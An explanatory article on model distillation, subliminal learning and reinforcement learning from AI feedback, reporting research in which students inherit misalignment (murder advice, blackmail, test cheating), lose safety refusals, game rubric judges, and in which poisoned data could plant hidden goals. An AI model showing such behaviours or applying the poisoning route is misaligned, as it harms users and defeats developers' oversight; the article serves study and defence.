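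The teacher's performance is the second limit, and smaller students stay further below it. The shares are lower in thinking mode partly because the teacher is much better in that mode, with a p@1 of 85.7% against 59.5% in non-thinking mode. But the two smaller students also ended up with lower scores in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode. Their starting points differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result fits the earlier evidence that a small student can learn less from a stronger teacher.

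### Why the smallest students stopped stopping

After training, the thinking students' answers were right more often, but the two smaller students gave fewer answers. The 0.6B student marked no answer in 33% of its attempts before training and 58% after, and all of the unanswered attempts after training reached the token limit.

At the sixth training step, all three students suddenly began to finish their reasoning less often. Between the first five steps and the next five, the share of responses with finished reasoning fell from 58% to 11% for the 0.6B student, from 45% to 13% for the 1.7B, and from 62% to 21% for the 4B.

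To find out why, the researchers had the teacher score the students' earliest responses. At the point where a student had ended its reasoning, the teacher typically gave the end marker a probability of 98% for the 4B student and 67% for the 0.6B student, so it would usually have stopped there too. But in a typical response that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability for the marker never rose above about one in ten million. The teacher stops at the end of a finished derivation, and a very small student rarely gets that far, so the teacher's scores don't train the student to end a rambling response.

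Distillation mostly preserved the students' tendency to finish a response when their answer was correct, and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Before training, the three students finished responses at broadly similar rates, but 52% of the 4B student's finished responses were correct, compared with 13% for the 1.7B and 4% for the 0.6B. By the end of training, the 4B student finished 23% of its training responses, the 1.7B 6% and the 0.6B 2%. The 4B student recovered in the final tests, where its longer reasoning usually fit within the 30,720-token limit on competition problems.

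Distillation hardly changed where the student would place the end marker in a given text. The researchers tested this on Alibaba's finished 0.6B model, which they also put through 20 steps of distillation. Given the same text as before, the model still stopped in the same places. But its own writing had changed, so it reached fewer places where it would stop. The researchers therefore think a remedy has to act on the responses that run on, not on the marker.

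Raising the training limit to 16,384 tokens delayed the collapse by only one step. Alibaba's finished 0.6B model, which had already learned from larger teachers, did better. It ended about 75% of its responses at the start of training, and its stopping rate stayed above half that level through the 20 steps. About 35% of its stops were correct, a much higher share than the other 0.6B student's. A very small student can evidently keep the ability to stop if it starts with enough good stops.

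On the problems where the researchers could check, the right number appeared in 24% of the 0.6B student's unfinished attempts, compared with 4% expected by chance. The student typically wrote another 20,000 characters after it. Writing the right number doesn't mean the student had solved the problem. When the researchers inserted the end marker into 288 unfinished attempts by the further-distilled Alibaba model, the model gave the right answer in only 10%. Many of its continuations ran out of space, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

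### Skills transfer better than facts

The first limit is that on-policy distillation seems mainly to help a student use what it already knows. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in October in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, by building a small artificial world in which they controlled exactly what the student knew.

The facts were 25 random tables, each mapping any two digits to a third. Table 3, for instance, turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025, because it maps 1 and 5 to 9, 2 and 6 to 0, and so on. The entries follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one. The skill was combining lookups in the right order. In a chain, such as $((a \circ b) \circ c) \circ d$, each step uses the result just before it. In a tree, such as $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$, the model has to set one result aside while it works out another.

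The student had learned 20 of the tables and could do chains, but it scored close to zero on the other five tables and on trees. One teacher had also learned those five tables, and another had learned trees. Both teachers started as copies of the student, so neither had an advantage in size. Tang and Yang repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

Students of the tree teacher reached 79% on kinds of tree that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students taught by an unimproved copy of the student. Students of the table teacher got only 13% of single lookups in the new tables right, and 0.5% of chained lookups. They laid out the steps of the chain correctly but filled in wrong numbers.

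The cause lies mostly in reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose the furniture shop starts selling a sofa with a seven-year guarantee. The teacher gives "seven" 98% and "two" and "five" 1% each. The student has never heard of the sofa and gives "two" and "five" about 50% each and "seven" one in a million. Let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token, and $D$ the reverse KL divergence, here about 3.9. For one update, the push that training gives to the token's raw score is

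$$p\left(\ln\frac{q}{p} + D\right) \text{ with reverse KL}, \qquad q - p \text{ with forward KL}.$$

For "seven", the first comes to about 0.00002 and the second to 0.98. With reverse KL, the probabilities of "two" and "five" hardly change either, because the teacher gives both the same low probability and shifting weight from one to the other would not reduce the loss. The student keeps choosing between "two" and "five" and gets almost no training signal towards "seven".

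When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 33% to 94% for Google's Gemma-2-2B. Using text written by the student instead of the teacher made almost no difference to learning the facts, but it helped with the trees in most comparisons. One objective that mixes forward and reverse KL scored 64% on the tables and 86% on the trees, better than either kind of KL alone on both tasks.

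The experiments also used real questions. A teacher trained on 809 facts from 2026 correctly answered 85% of the questions about them. Its student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, even though distillation used the same questions. A teacher trained on competition mathematics raised the student from 35 to 48 correct answers out of 201. The facts teacher also raised the mathematics score, to 39, so the gain due to the mathematics teacher may be closer to nine problems than thirteen. These results show much more clearly that distillation failed to pass on facts than that it passed on skills.

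Tang and Yang cite other work that did transfer facts through on-policy distillation, using a teacher that had the extra information in its prompt. Still, a shop that wants its small model to know the catalogue would do better to fine-tune the model on text about the catalogue or put the relevant page in its prompt.

### What an equal score leaves out

Even a student that matches its teacher's score may have lost something the score does not measure. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, puts the point formally. Let $m$ be the main test score, $c$ some other ability that matters in use, and $T$ and $S$ the teacher and student. Developers often proceed as though

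$$m(S) \approx m(T) \implies c(S) \approx c(T),$$

and there is no reason why that should hold. Distillation only pulls the student towards the teacher on the outputs and inputs that training covers.

A test that counts only right answers doesn't show whether a student has learned to abstain. If a teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the other 20, and its student answers the same 80 correctly but makes up answers to the rest, both score 80%, but the student would give the shop's customers 20 false replies. A test that asks each question once in its standard form also doesn't measure robustness, meaning steady performance when someone rewords or tampers with the input. And an average over common cases is weak evidence of how the student handles rare ones, such as a delivery left with a neighbour.

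The Qwen3 students show the last kind of loss. In thinking mode, the 0.6B student's average score rose from 23.8% to 29.4%. But after training it failed every attempt at 22 problems it had solved at least once before, and it solved only 9 that it had never solved before. Some of this is luck, since a student that solves a problem once in 48 attempts may well miss it in the next 48, but luck should produce about as many gains as losses.

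The same experiment produced a misleading score. The 1.7B student that began with the teacher's own solutions scored 39.4% after distillation, almost exactly the same as the one that began with short public solutions. But the student trained on the teacher's solutions never finished an attempt. It marked about 185 answers per attempt on average, and the scoring gave credit if any of them was right. *Solving Without Stopping* puts its score at 25.4% when only the last answer counts.

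On robustness, Wenshuo Wang cites a study of distilled models for computer code that introduced a testing method called MetaCompress. Under adversarial attack (deliberate changes to the input), the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers'. If a teacher lost 10 points, a student could lose 38.5. The study also found that students behaved differently from their teachers in up to 62% of cases, differences that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Both figures are maximums, so a typical student probably loses much less.

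### Confidence the student has not earned

Calibration matters most when a small model's own confidence determines whether a case goes to a larger one. Suppose the shop's small model passes a case up to the large one whenever its confidence is below 90%. On some kind of complaint, the teacher is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The student has learned to report the same confidence but is right only 75% of the time, so in 1,000 such complaints it gives 250 wrong replies and passes none of the cases up. A well-calibrated student with the same ability would report 75% confidence and pass them all up. The shop would pay more, but the large model would handle those complaints.

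The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The student in the example has a calibration error of 0.20 on those complaints.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse even as ability improves, because the teacher has information that the student lacks. It proposes training the student's confidence towards a target taken from the student itself, which in the example would be 75% instead of the teacher's 95%.

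The loss does not seem inevitable. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changed the training objective and got higher accuracy and lower calibration error than plain on-policy distillation on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was scored on the answer the student gave most often over several attempts. Tasks with many steps are harder, because an early mistake takes the student into situations its teacher would seldom have met. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that tested whether a distilled student's confidence predicts its success over a whole multi-step task. A company that relies on such a student to ask for help would have to measure this itself.

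### Copies without the safeguards

Distillation can also fail to pass on safeguards, especially when an outsider does it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) described how outsiders collect its models' outputs without permission and train their own models on them. OpenAI warned that such a copy can gain advanced abilities without the original's safety protections, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point, as does *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

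A collection of 100,000 answers about finding flaws in software contains a lot about finding flaws and hardly anything about when to refuse. A large model's safeguards also include separate programs that screen requests and replies, and training a student on the large model's text doesn't copy those programs.

OpenAI's published experiment measured only the first half of the claim, the transfer of ability. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that OpenAI had a GPT-6 Astra-class model do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of another model on the results. One copy saw the teacher's full reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that OpenAI shows to users. After some reinforcement learning, and with the largest allowance for reasoning, the first copy scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws,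 and the second scored 26.2%. With a small allowance, the first scored 13.6% and the second 18.0%.

So full reasoning seems to be the better teaching material when the student has room to use it, which is OpenAI's case for hiding it. The experiment did not test whether either copy would refuse a dangerous request. The companies also have a commercial interest in discouraging copies, but their argument is plausible, and including refusals in the training text may not be enough. Wenshuo Wang cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which distillation meant to protect models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) made them less safe.

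### Losses worth accepting

Developers accept some losses when they make small models. A model that answers delivery queries doesn't need to solve competition problems, and for a narrow, low-risk job, developers may need to check only the main score. Wang accepts this, and also that a student may improve on its teacher by dropping a bad habit, such as refusing harmless requests. Wang proposes only that developers state which losses matter for the intended use, which they measured, and why the rest are acceptable.

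Alibaba's finished 0.6B model stopped less often after the 20 extra steps of distillation, but even this was partly an improvement. The share of attempts in which it stopped with a wrong answer fell from 49.2% to 12.7%, while the share in which it stopped with a right one barely changed, from 30.5% to 31.1%. Longer responses alone do not explain this. When the researchers stretched all the original responses by the same factor, until as few fitted within the limit as after training, stops with a right answer fell to 22.9% of attempts and stops with a wrong one fell only to 21.1%.

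The model had therefore replaced many wrong answers with no answer. That could be better for the furniture shop, because a program can easily detect a reply that hit the token limit and send the case elsewhere, while a confident wrong answer looks like any other reply. But the customer would first have to wait for the model to write 16,384 tokens, and the shop would have to pay for them.

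## Subliminal learning: traits a student inherits without being taught them

Distillation can also give a student traits that its training text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (preprint July 2025, published in *Nature* in April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on lists of numbers written by a teacher that favoured owls, and the student began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The result undermines a common safety routine, in which a developer has a teacher write a large amount of text, filters out anything objectionable and trains the student on the rest.

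### The experiments

The researchers made the teacher by giving a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) describing a love of owls. The teacher continued lists such as "285, 574, 384", and a program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned it on the remaining lists and then asked it in many different wordings what its favourite animal was.

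With a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite (Nature Asia, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, 2026). The control is needed because fine-tuning on thousands of number lists might change what a model says about animals, regardless of who wrote the lists. The method doesn't take much data. Using the original code, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría had each teacher write 30,000 lists and trained each student on 10,000 of them (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

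Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, one that gave malicious answers. Scientific American reported that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still picked up the misalignment. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student answered that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", according to Live Science. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity.

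Number lists are unusual training data, so the researchers also tried code and written-out mathematical reasoning. In the reasoning experiment, the misaligned teacher had been fine-tuned to write insecure code, which tends to make a model misaligned well beyond programming. The researchers trained the student only on solutions with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

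The filters do not seem to have missed any obvious sign of the trait. The researchers could not reliably spot it when they read examples by hand, and neither could the language models they asked to look for it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists from a teacher with a trait from ordinary lists. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

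### Why the starting weights matter

Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano shifted the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. Transfer mostly failed between different GPT models too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* therefore states that transfer requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones.

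Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let training on the trait move the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Take any input at all, such as a list of numbers, and let $J$ record how much each output on that input changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step to shrink the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, its parameters move by

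$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the two models' outputs on that input differ. The teacher's step strengthened the trait, so a small step partly in that direction strengthens it in the student too.

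A model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero. The model's preference for owls is $a$, and the numbers it writes depend on $a + b$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $a$ to 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. The student trains only on those numbers and matches them by raising both parameters to 0.05, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. In a student built from a different base model, the numbers might depend on $b - a$. Training would then match the same shift by raising $b$ to 0.05 and lowering $a$ to −0.05, so that student's preference for owls would fall slightly.

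The theorem covers a single small step on the teacher's exact outputs and does not predict how strong the effect will be. Real students take hundreds or thousands of steps on sampled text. Still, Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The student trained on no images of digits and none of the teacher's digit scores, only on the teacher's other outputs, yet it learned to recognise digits.

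### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers often fine-tune with a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its parameters in large tables. One with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million parameters, and full fine-tuning can change them all. LoRA freezes the table $W_0$ and trains two thin ones, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

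where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the rank. At rank 8, training adjusts 64,000 parameters instead of 16 million, and it can change the table in only eight independent directions.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (rank 8 for cats, rank 64 for eagles) and weak at very low and high ranks. It disappeared under full fine-tuning.

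Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed in November that most of this pattern came from the experimental settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also developed a strong preference for cats.

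For high-rank students, the variety of lists mattered more than repetition. Going over the same 10,000 lists 40 times gave them a weaker preference than going over 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suspect that students learn the simplest way to predict the numbers. A student with many free parameters and few examples can memorise the lists. With fewer parameters or more examples, memorising becomes harder, and a single broad shift towards the teacher's behaviour becomes simpler. Penalties that limit how much the student's parameters change made transfer stronger in most of their tests, although one would expect them to protect the student.

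So the claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact looks wrong, although the observation behind it holds for small datasets. Feng and colleagues also report each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary training run.

Their results do not contradict another of Nief and colleagues' findings. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. If the furniture shop replaces the default system prompt with its own, it may unintentionally suppress an inherited trait. It may also miss the trait if it tests the model with one prompt and deploys it with another.

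### What the student learns

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific account. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that someone adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction, such as towards talking about cats. The researchers computed one for the teacher by averaging over many inputs $x$:

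$$v_{\text{teacher}} = E[h(\text{trait prompt}, x)] - E[h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations. They found that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction.

They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait, so the vector probably explains only part of it.

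This account also predicts which traits transfer. In Qwen, steering failed to produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not inherit those preferences either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar link in smaller models, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference. Blank and colleagues were wrong about one detail, that the effect needs an optimiser like Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Feng and colleagues.

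Zur, Loftus and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, that some words and numbers become entangled in training, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Blank and colleagues cite work in which traits still transferred without the entangled numbers.

Yet individual numbers do have some influence. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher and trained models on uniformly random numbers. They estimated which numbers would push the model away from elephants and excluded those from the training signal, and the model's stated favourite animal changed. The useful numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The link between a number and an elephant seems to be an accident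 of a particular set of parameters, like the signs in the two-parameter example.

### Which models and traits show the effect

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment on three open models, with five training runs per trait. The effect was large in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Google's Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral-8B. In Qwen, students of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Teachers that wrote chess moves instead of numbers also passed on their preferences, though generally less strongly.

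The researchers suggest that whatever makes Ministral different might point to a way to avoid the problem. That seems premature, since they trained every model at rank 8 with one learning rate, and Feng and colleagues showed how much those settings matter. Ministral might show the same problem with other settings or more data.

Favourite animals are also a simple kind of trait, which *Nature*'s press release lists as a limitation of the original study. *Beyond Owls* (2026) went somewhat further by testing a useful skill. A Qwen3.6 teacher fine-tuned to count letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the untrained model's 26.6%, so a useful skill can evidently be passed on this way too.

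### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested the shared-base condition with small models whose training histories they could compare closely. They mainly used Pythia models, which come in versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. The table covers students trained on number lists. A run counts as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

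| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability, among successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 points |

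All these success rates are well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though they make a very large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a normal distillation run would probably show even less transfer.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with on-policy distillation. They fine-tuned teachers on documents that presented the bear as people's favourite animal, and removed student text that mentioned bears or related words. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

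This is probably because the channel is less hidden. At every position the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, including "bear", even when the word never appears in the text. When the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names from the comparison, transfer dropped sharply. It almost disappeared from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, but some remained between copies of the same model. A developer who filters the text in on-policy distillation is therefore filtering what the student wrote, while the bias is transmitted through the teacher's scores.

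Teachers can also influence students from other model families through ordinary prose. In Draganov and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, teachers that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed every answer that referred to it. Students from other families still acquired the preference. According to Feng and colleagues' review of the dispute, later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the text that people and language models can often spot. Phantom transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from weak hints. Such hints can't explain the results in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where students picked up a teacher's preference from its faithful paraphrases of other text, even when the meaning of the text opposed the preference.

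### Teachers from the student's own family

Developers often pick a teacher from the student's model family, partly because the two break text into the same tokens. The 2026 systems in which several specialists teach one student come closest to the conditions of the original experiment, because teacher and student usually descend from the same model. If reinforcement learning has taught a programming specialist to cheat on tests, the student might inherit that tendency from the specialist's honest solutions, even if the developer removes every solution that cheats.

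A large teacher and a small student cannot share starting weights because they differ in size. Evidence from Pythia suggests that hidden transfer between them through text will be weak. This is somewhat reassuring for arrangements like Qwen3's, but filtering can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a realistic example in which Gemini 3.1 Pro taught the smaller Gemini 3 Flash through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The company's models tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and they sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Flash showed both traits after training on Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts, but largely lost them when trained on answers to the same prompts from other companies' models.

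The researchers then dropped the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, which had almost no effect on the student's confusion about dates. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with another model's removed the confusion. The same happened with blackmail when they tried both methods on 540 role-play prompts. After a deletion, the student has no examples of how to treat dates properly, and it seems to learn from related behaviour in the remaining answers instead. If the furniture shop finds that its teacher is rude about refunds, it should replace those replies with polite ones instead of only deleting them.

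Google DeepMind takes these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Flash and Pro started from different weights and some traits transferred much more than others. That is probably right, and a student can learn a lot from mild, visible versions of a habit. The distinction matters less to a developer than it seems, because deleting the worst examples doesn't stop the transfer in either case.

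Outsiders could exploit the effect. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could train a malicious goal into a model, use it to write training data that looks useful, and publish the data. If someone else fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model might acquire the goal. He thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

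### Defences

Choosing a teacher with a different base model removes the strongest form of the effect, but it doesn't stop phantom transfer. Another drawback is that students tend to learn less from teachers that reason differently from them. Paraphrasing the prompts and mixing text from several teachers both reduce transfer, according to the review of earlier work in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), though phantom transfer has persisted despite paraphrasing.

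Another method, inoculation prompting, puts the trait into the student's prompt during training. If the prompt includes "You love owls", the student can match the teacher's numbers without changing its own preferences, and the developer removes the prompt afterwards. How well this works can depend on how precisely the prompt names the trait. Removing the steering vector has the same drawback, since someone has to know which vector to remove, and a developer who knew about the trait could usually just test for it.

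Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait that nobody has named. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. Every run changes the parameters by some update $\Delta_j$. A trait that the teacher puts into everything it writes should appear in each update to about the same degree, while skills should vary from task to task. The estimate of the trait's direction is

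$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert},$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update and $S$ measures how much the updates vary in each direction. Suppose three updates contain 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 units of the trait and 2, 5 and 8 units of programming skill. The average contains five times as much skill as trait. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely at the trait. The developer can then exaggerate that direction until the model starts bringing up owls unprompted, and subtract it once the trait is clear.

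In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, STIFLE recovered the animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. However, it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks and appears evenly across datasets. Egan and colleagues argue that an uneven trait is less dangerous because students won't inherit it reliably. But a tendency to sabotage only payment software could be uneven and still do serious harm. A habit of cheating on programming tests might violate the first assumption, since it comes with higher scores.

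STIFLE also needs several training runs, whereas the "weight lens" in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) needs only one. It identifies the trait from a single student's parameters, and it succeeded for nearly every student the researchers tested. Some of those traits would have been easy to miss in use. When the researchers connected the students to an image generator, the generator drew the inherited animal more often than before but showed no sign of an inherited colour or style.

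## Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: a large model's verdicts as reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the small model writes answers, the large model judges them, and training makes the small model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge favours. The large model doesn't have to write examples for the small one to copy. One verdict on a whole answer carries less information than a teacher's score for every token, but the developer can define a good answer for the judge in ordinary language. The judge can then apply that standard even to answers quite different from what it would have written.

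As in distillation, the large model has no role after training ends. The developer has final authority because it writes the standard and decides which version of the student to release.

### From a comparison to a reward

The classic version has four steps:

1. The small model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and some written principles, and picks the better answer. The software records how much probability the judge gives to "A" and to "B".
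3. After many thousands of comparisons, the developer trains a reward model on them. This is a separate model that gives any single answer a score.
4. The small model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the score.

Step 3 needs a rule that turns comparisons into scores. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, a relative of the one behind chess ratings:

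$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

Suppose the furniture shop's principles rank agreement with the refund policy above friendliness. Reply A correctly promises the money within ten days. Reply B is much warmer but promises it within two. The judge gives A 90% and B 10%. Early in its training, the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5, so the formula gives A only a 38% chance of winning. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient proportional to the gap between 90% and 38%. The gradient reaches zero when A leads by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the formula also gives A 90%.

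Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first (or, in some models, second), so developers often ask twice with the order swapped and average the results.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a student $\pi$ that maximises

$$E[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the student before this training and KL is the divergence that on-policy distillation also uses. The second term keeps the student from drifting far from its starting point, where the reward model has seen few examples and its scores mean little.

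A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each new answer directly. This takes more compute, because the large model has to process every answer the student generates during training, but the scores don't become outdated as the student's answers change.

### Replacing human raters

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to save human labour, when developers relied on paid raters to compare chatbot answers. They first had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of principles, and fine-tuned it on the revisions. Then a model compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, using a principle drawn at random from the list. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

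*RLAIF* (Lee et al., Google, 2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback for training a model to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of the same model without that training 71% of the time. The figure for human feedback was 73%, and the two trained models tied when compared directly.

They also varied the size of the labelling model. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, a smaller one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. When the smallest model labelled the data for a student of its own size, people still preferred the trained student's summaries 68% of the time, only about three points less than with the largest labeller. This suggests that a mediocre labeller can be good enough for short summaries and a modest amount of training, although problems appear with more training.

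### Grading by rubric

A pairwise verdict doesn't give the developer much to inspect. Many newer systems therefore give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt, and the judge decides yes or no on each. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models this way to answer medical and scientific questions. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

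$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The furniture shop might give 5 points for the right refund period, 2 for quoting the order number, 1 for an apology, and −4 for promising anything the policy does not allow. A reply with the right period, an apology and no false promise, but no order number, scores $(5 + 1 + 4)/12 \approx 0.83$. If the judge accepts the words "your order" as an order number, the same reply scores 1.0, and the student gets no extra reward for quoting the actual number.

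The main student was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. It wrote several answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The judge in one pair of runs was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. In the other pair it was GPT-4o-mini, an older and much cheaper OpenAI model. To check both judges, the researchers had three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The mix of companies matters because judges can favour models related to themselves.

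Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the student's training score and the score the panel gave it rose together. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

### When the score rises and quality falls

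*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a bias towards length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise averages out over thousands of answers, but bias does not. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher marks to longer replies. Early in training, the student makes plenty of real mistakes, and correcting them raises its score more than padding does. Once the easy mistakes are gone, padding may be the easiest way left to raise the score. The result is over-optimisation, with replies eventually so long that a customer struggles to find the refund date.

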